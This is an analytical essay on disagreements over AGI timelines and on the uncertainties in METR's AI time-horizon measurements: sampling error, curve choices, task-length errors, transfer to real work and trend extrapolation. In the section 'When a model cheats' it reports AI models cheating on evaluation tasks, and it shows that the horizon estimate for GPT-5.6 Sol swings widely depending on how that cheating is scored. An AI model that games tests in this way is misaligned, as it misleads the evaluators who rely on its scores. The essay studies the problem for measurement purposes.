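Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional who is better than about 90% of colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Metaculus's definition of a general AI system also requires it to assemble a model car. A superhuman AI researcher only has to be good at AI research. Even the same people can give very different dates for similar-sounding milestones. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better than people by 2047, but didn't give the same chance to machines being able to fully automate every occupation until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents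 didn't have a settled view.

Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. The median answer was 2030 in the AI Digest's survey and 2047 for AI Impacts' question about tasks, although both used the same definition. People who follow a website about rapid AI progress are more likely to expect rapid progress.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same definition. Suppose Eva and Finn both accept that the best model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. Eva thinks AI will be able to run research projects once its horizon reaches a working month, or 170 hours, and that horizons double every four months. She expects this in 14 months. Finn thinks it will take a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours, and that doublings will soon take 18 months because spending can't keep growing so fast. He expects it in just over 15 years. METR's measurements don't show how long a horizon is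 enough, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead doubt that any finite horizon clearly marks the point where AI can take over coding. They add that people disagree strongly about whether the growth of horizons will speed up, which leads to "vastly different predictions".

People also weigh the evidence differently. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100, and thinks forecasters should now rely on data from actual work. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If they are right, progress could slow when spending does. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reviews evidence that includes soaring AI revenue and AI's continuing difficulty in running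 a business. Someone who thinks AGI requires the skills to run a business can accept the revenue figures and still expect AGI to take a long time.

Short-term forecasts have so far done little to show who is right about when human-level AI will arrive. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected it by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark results about as well as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what those scores mean for AGI. To test such views against each other, forecasters would have to predict outcomes in the next year or two on which the two sides disagree, such as how often an agent finishes a week of ordinary office work without help.

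## Does more data reduce uncertainty or move it elsewhere?

Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2050 can agree on every published score, so more scores may not bring their forecasts closer together. Whether they do depends on which kind of uncertainty the new data reduces. METR's time horizons are a good case study because METR has published its margins of error, its results for each task and its corrections, and other researchers have reanalysed the results.

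### Four kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a company reads that the best model has a time horizon of four hours, and wants to know what length of task it could give an AI agent next year. Its answer can go wrong in four ways:

- Sampling uncertainty arises because METR's tasks are a small selection of those it could have used. The model might have done better or worse on another selection.
- Modelling choices matter because METR's researchers have to pick a curve, settle how long each task takes people and decide what counts as a success. Other reasonable choices give other horizons.
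- Transfer from the test to the world is uncertain because the company's tasks differ from METR's.
- The future trend is uncertain because progress may speed up or slow down during the year.

It's easiest to compare these errors in doublings of task length. An error of one doubling means that the true horizon is twice or half the estimate, and an error of two means that it is four times or a quarter of it. If the test estimate and the transfer to real work have independent errors of typical sizes $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the total is

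$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$$

Suppose the test error and the transfer error are both 2 doublings. The total is then 2.8, so a horizon of four hours could easily mean anything from 34 minutes to 28 hours of the company's own work. If METR adds enough tasks to cut the test error to 0.5, the total falls only to 2.1, and the range is still 58 minutes to 17 hours. Even a perfect test would leave a total error of 2, whereas halving the transfer error once the test error is 0.5 would bring the total down to 1.1.

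These numbers are invented, but a transfer error of 2 is plausible. METR's outside testers took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained the software, which is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings.

Uncertainty about the trend adds an error that grows the further ahead the company forecasts, while the error in today's measurement stays the same size. A forecast that horizons will double every four months differs from a forecast that they will double every seven by 1.3 doublings after one year and 3.9 after three.

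### The newest model is always at the edge

To measure a horizon precisely, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model solves and plenty that it fails. Lee explains that when a model solves some of the hardest tasks, METR has little evidence for setting an upper limit on the estimate.

This happened with Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR put its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and considered the upper limit of over 20 hours likely to be noise. The suite had only 14 tasks that take people eight hours or more. In January 2026, METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31.

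The table gives METR's estimates from before and after the change, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals. Dividing the upper bound by the lower one shows how precise each estimate is. The last row uses the figures Lee reported in April.

| Model | Old suite | Upper ÷ lower | New suite | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 4.1 | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | 4.3 |
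| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 3.4 | 60 (32–106) | 3.3 |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 3.4 | 121 (74–201) | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 4.1 | 214 (117–480) | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 11.5 | 320 (170–729) | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 720 (300–3,960) | 13 |

The new tasks narrowed the interval most for Opus 4.5, because the old set had few tasks it couldn't do. They made little difference to the estimates for GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which rarely solve tasks that long. But METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart within a month of the change, and the interval for the best model was as wide as before. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

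Even a wide interval contains information. The lower bound of the interval for Opus 4.6 is five hours, about the same as the central estimate for Opus 4.5, so the newer model is probably better, though we can't tell from the data by how much.

Running the same tasks more often wouldn't reduce uncertainty much. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases. The expected figure would be about 60% if attempts were independent and only task length affected success. Once a model has failed a task twice, we usually learn little from a third attempt. If the correlation between attempts were 0.5, for example, six attempts would provide only as much information as 1.7 independent ones. METR therefore needs more tasks, including very long ones to measure the best models.

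In May, Marcus argued that it was wrong to say Mythos had "broken" the chart, because the existing tasks leave plenty of room to measure progress at 80% success. He was right that there is room, since Mythos's 80% horizon was only a few hours, well within the range the suite covers. But in a March note, METR had found that changing the curve could double recent models' 80% horizons, while it lowered their 50% horizons by at most 35%. Switching to 80% would therefore avoid the need for longer tasks, but make the result depend more on the choice of curve.

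### Long tasks have uncertain lengths

Very long tasks are hard for METR to time because few people will spend days on one. METR had human times for six of the 14 long tasks in its old suite (43%), but only five of the 31 in its new one (16%). Its researchers estimated the other lengths, sometimes with an expert's help.

METR found that about 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. The standard deviation of the error is about 1.1 doublings for one person's time and 1.5 for an estimate. Averaging three people's times would reduce the first figure to about 0.65. The enlarged suite therefore reduced sampling uncertainty for the best models partly by relying on less certain task lengths.

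Many of these errors cancel out, but errors on the longest tasks can make models look more capable than they are. Suppose ten tasks each take eight hours, and researchers estimate their lengths with an error of 1.5 doublings. On average, between one and two of the ten will be labelled as taking more than 24 hours. A model that solves those will seem able to do tasks of that length, even though they really take eight hours. METR's best guess was that correcting for such errors would cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

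### One set of results, several horizons

METR wrote the March note after correcting a modelling mistake, a penalty on steep curves that had made every curve a little too flat. In the note, METR examines what else in the analysis could change the results, mostly using Opus 4.6 as the example because that model was closest to the edge of the suite.

| Treatment of the Opus 4.6 results | 50% horizon |
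|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Unpublished tasks only, with the correction | 5.3 hours |

Surprisingly, giving the model credit for extra successes shortens its horizon in the second row. This happens because METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails those tasks, and the curve can fit such failures only by becoming flatter along its whole length. Suppose a model solves 70% of four-hour tasks. If the curve has a slope of 0.4 per doubling of task length, the model's success rate falls to 50% at 17 hours, compared with about eight hours if the slope is 0.8. A few careless mistakes on one-minute tasks can therefore add hours to the estimated horizon.

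About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning problems. Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half of its attempts on four of them, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. METR thinks these scores are genuine, because the model is also unusually good at similar work elsewhere. If so, a few tasks that suit the model added almost five hours to its horizon.

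All these values lie inside the published interval of 5 to 66 hours, but that interval only describes chance in the choice of tasks and attempts. Most of the alternative analyses lower the estimate, and together they take it almost to the bottom of the interval. Someone who knew only the interval might consider 30 hours as plausible as six, but the analyses in the note make six more plausible.

More data can settle some of these choices. METR tested each curve by hiding a group of related tasks, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the hidden results. A version that gave every model the same slope made the best predictions. Correcting for errors in task lengths also brought the estimates from several of the curves closer together, to between 6.8 and 7.9 hours on the full suite.

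### When a model cheats

People have to decide what counts as a success, however much data they collect. Before METR publishes a time horizon, it uses language models and keyword searches to look for cheating in the attempts, and several people then review the suspicious ones and decide how to score them.

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 tasks honestly, fails ten and cheats on ten. Its success rate is 80% if cheating counts as failure, 90% if it counts as success and 89% if the evaluator leaves out the tasks on which the model cheated. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. An evaluator who leaves those tasks out assumes that they were no harder for the model than the others.

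When a model solves most of the suite, a difference of a few percentage points in its success rate can greatly change its estimated time horizon. METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, a wider range than the confidence interval for Opus 4.6. METR's suite at the time had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the two higher estimates are extrapolations beyond the data.

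### Why the trend is steadier than any single point

METR's January revision also changed its estimates for models it had already tested. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance. It also switched the tests to different software, which on the old tasks alone raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 minutes to 164 and lowered o3's from 94 to 78.

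METR gives both old and new horizon figures for seven models, and only the new figure for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 falls outside its old interval. This was an easy test, though, because the intervals describe how much a horizon might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old suite.

Progress looked faster after the revision because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose. The doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. For the whole period since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, but METR reused its old figures for the earliest models instead of retesting them.

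| Models included | Doubling time (new suite) | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

For a forecaster, the choice of period matters more than the statistical error within one. For models since 2023, the 95% interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, or growth of 4.8 to 11 times a year. That is much narrower than the range in the table.

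Within a given period, an error in a single model's horizon has little effect on the estimated doubling time. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.6 came out 35 months later with one of 12 hours, which is 7.7 doublings, or one every 4.6 months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was five hours, the doubling time was 5.5 months, and if it was 66 hours, the doubling time was 3.5 months. A 13-fold uncertainty in the model's horizon therefore produces only a 1.6-fold uncertainty in the doubling time. Including the models in between further reduces the effect of any one error. A check of METR's results posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026 also found that the doubling times are more robust than the individual horizons, which it did not find robust.

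The reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian supports the trend in another way. They used the results of 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task is for AI, and compared this with human working time. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They found this roughly true overall, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. A model therefore needed much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

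Some of the chart's apparent leap from GPT-4 to its successors came from moving through a range of tasks that were about equally hard. The alternative method's estimates predicted hidden results better on all 12 measures than the baseline, a version of METR's method with one slope for all models. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same estimates.

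Nguyen and Fithian also left out human time and plotted each model's estimated ability directly. After rescaling, the series was almost identical to METR's. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of how much models have improved at these tasks, even if its scale of minutes and hours is a bit distorted. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that there is no reason to expect human time and difficulty to be related in the same way for tasks longer than those tested so far. If difficulty stops rising somewhere beyond 30 hours, a slightly better model could appear to gain several doublings at once.

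### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update intended to reduce two of the four uncertainties. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, to measure models that were too capable for the old suite, and tasks that need judgement, to see how far success on clear-cut tasks carries over to other work.

On the longer tasks, horizons kept growing exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. This doubling time is between the January estimates for models since 2023 (4.3 months) and since 2024 (2.9 months). The similar pace on harder tasks is encouraging, since a trend that depended on one particular suite could easily have broken. But METR had to estimate how long people would need for the new tasks, so the results are probably affected by the errors in task length that it described in March.

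The models were weaker at judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and in another test models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason, according to Newsroom America, is that much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Developers can easily use it when a computer can check the answer, but not when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with the choice of a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks as unrealistic, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

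Tests of judgement are closer to real research but harder to score. In METR's study of software repairs, maintainers rejected about a third of the human repairs that their projects had already accepted. Graders of research ideas may well disagree even more. By adding such tasks, METR accepts more uncertainty about each score to reduce uncertainty about whether the score is relevant to real research.

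In other kinds of work, too, the time a task takes people is a limited guide to how hard it is for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on long tasks that people do with ordinary computer programs. Of the tasks that take a skilled person over two hours, 76% were hard for agents, compared with 57% of those that take between 30 minutes and two hours and 44% of those that take under 30 minutes. Many short tasks were hard because agents had to read the screen and react to what happened on it. A company that used METR's curve to choose office tasks for agents would often be wrong to assume that short ones were safe to delegate.

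The speed of progress may not carry over either. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found an acceleration mostly concern programming and mathematics, where companies have deliberately tried to improve their models and computers can check the answers.

### What is better known, and what isn't

Researchers do know more than they did in early 2025. Every analysis of Opus 4.6 in METR's March note puts its time horizon above five hours, so anyone who predicted that progress would stall at one hour was wrong under all of them. Estimates for most older models are within a factor of about two either way. People who reanalyse METR's data now seldom dispute that horizons have grown, but they argue about exactly how fast and why.

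Fast growth also makes some measurement errors less important. Suppose a test is wrong by a factor of four, or two doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the estimated date when models reach a given horizon will be off by about seven months. With a doubling time of seven months, it would have been off by 14 months. An official who needs to know roughly when models will be able to do week-long tasks can still use such a test.

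That reasoning works only if the gap between tests and real work stays constant. Naam points out that under exponential growth even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, which would delay AI's effects by two years at the pace of METR's update. But he thinks the gap is widening. The success rates that OpenAI published for its own research tasks imply, very roughly, that its agents' 50% horizon doubled every five months between March and October. At that rate, the gap would double about every 13 months if horizons in tests double every 3.6 months. But the five-month figure is too rough to show whether the gap is widening. Whether it is matters more for predicting AI's effects than whether Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 7 hours or 12.

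Uncertainty about the newest models has hardly shrunk, because each improvement in the suite helps only until better models arrive. Uncertainty about their effects has shrunk just as little. Even after eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR thought progress there could have sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

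### When a new question is progress

Scientists often answer one question and then find a harder one that it raises. This is progress if the first answer holds up and somebody can answer the second question.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), for example, reanalyses tens of thousands of METR's attempts to study how the risk that an agent goes wrong changes while it works on a task. This matters to anyone deciding how long to leave an agent alone, but METR's curves can't show it. Suppose half of all tasks give an agent no trouble, and in the other half it has a 75% chance of going wrong in each hour. The risk is constant within each task, but the agent will complete 62.5% of one-hour tasks and 53% of two-hour tasks. Someone who saw only the curve would infer that the risk falls from 37.5% in the first hour to 15% in the second. It appears to fall because the agents that get through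 the first hour are mostly the ones with easy tasks.

Repeated attempts can reveal the difference, because the agent will complete the same easy tasks every time. The answer still depends on assumptions that, according to the paper, the data can't confirm, such as that task difficulty varies by the same amount at every task length. But an experiment could test those assumptions, and the question is narrower than "how good are AI agents?"

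In 2023 people could reasonably disagree about whether a language model would ever complete hours of programming on its own. Now they disagree about whether models that can do this will also develop the judgement to choose good research projects. METR can repeat its evaluation-design test on each new model, and AI companies could use the results to help estimate how soon they could hand over more of their research to models.

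The horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol depends mainly on a rule about cheating, so people could collect thousands more attempts and still disagree about it by a factor of 24. Asking how often the model cheats, and whether it can do the same tasks when it has no chance to cheat, would be more informative than asking for its exact horizon.

People may also move to a new question to avoid admitting they were wrong about the old one. A sceptic can dismiss each test once models pass it, and an enthusiast can dismiss each test that models fail. Both can guard against this by saying beforehand which result would change their minds. Suppose Eva and Finn accept the same horizon, but Eva expects AI to run research projects in 14 months and Finn expects it in 15 years. They could agree that Finn will bring his date forward if METR's staff find at least half of the AI-designed evaluations useful by the end of 2027,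 and that Eva will push hers back if the staff still find none useful by then.
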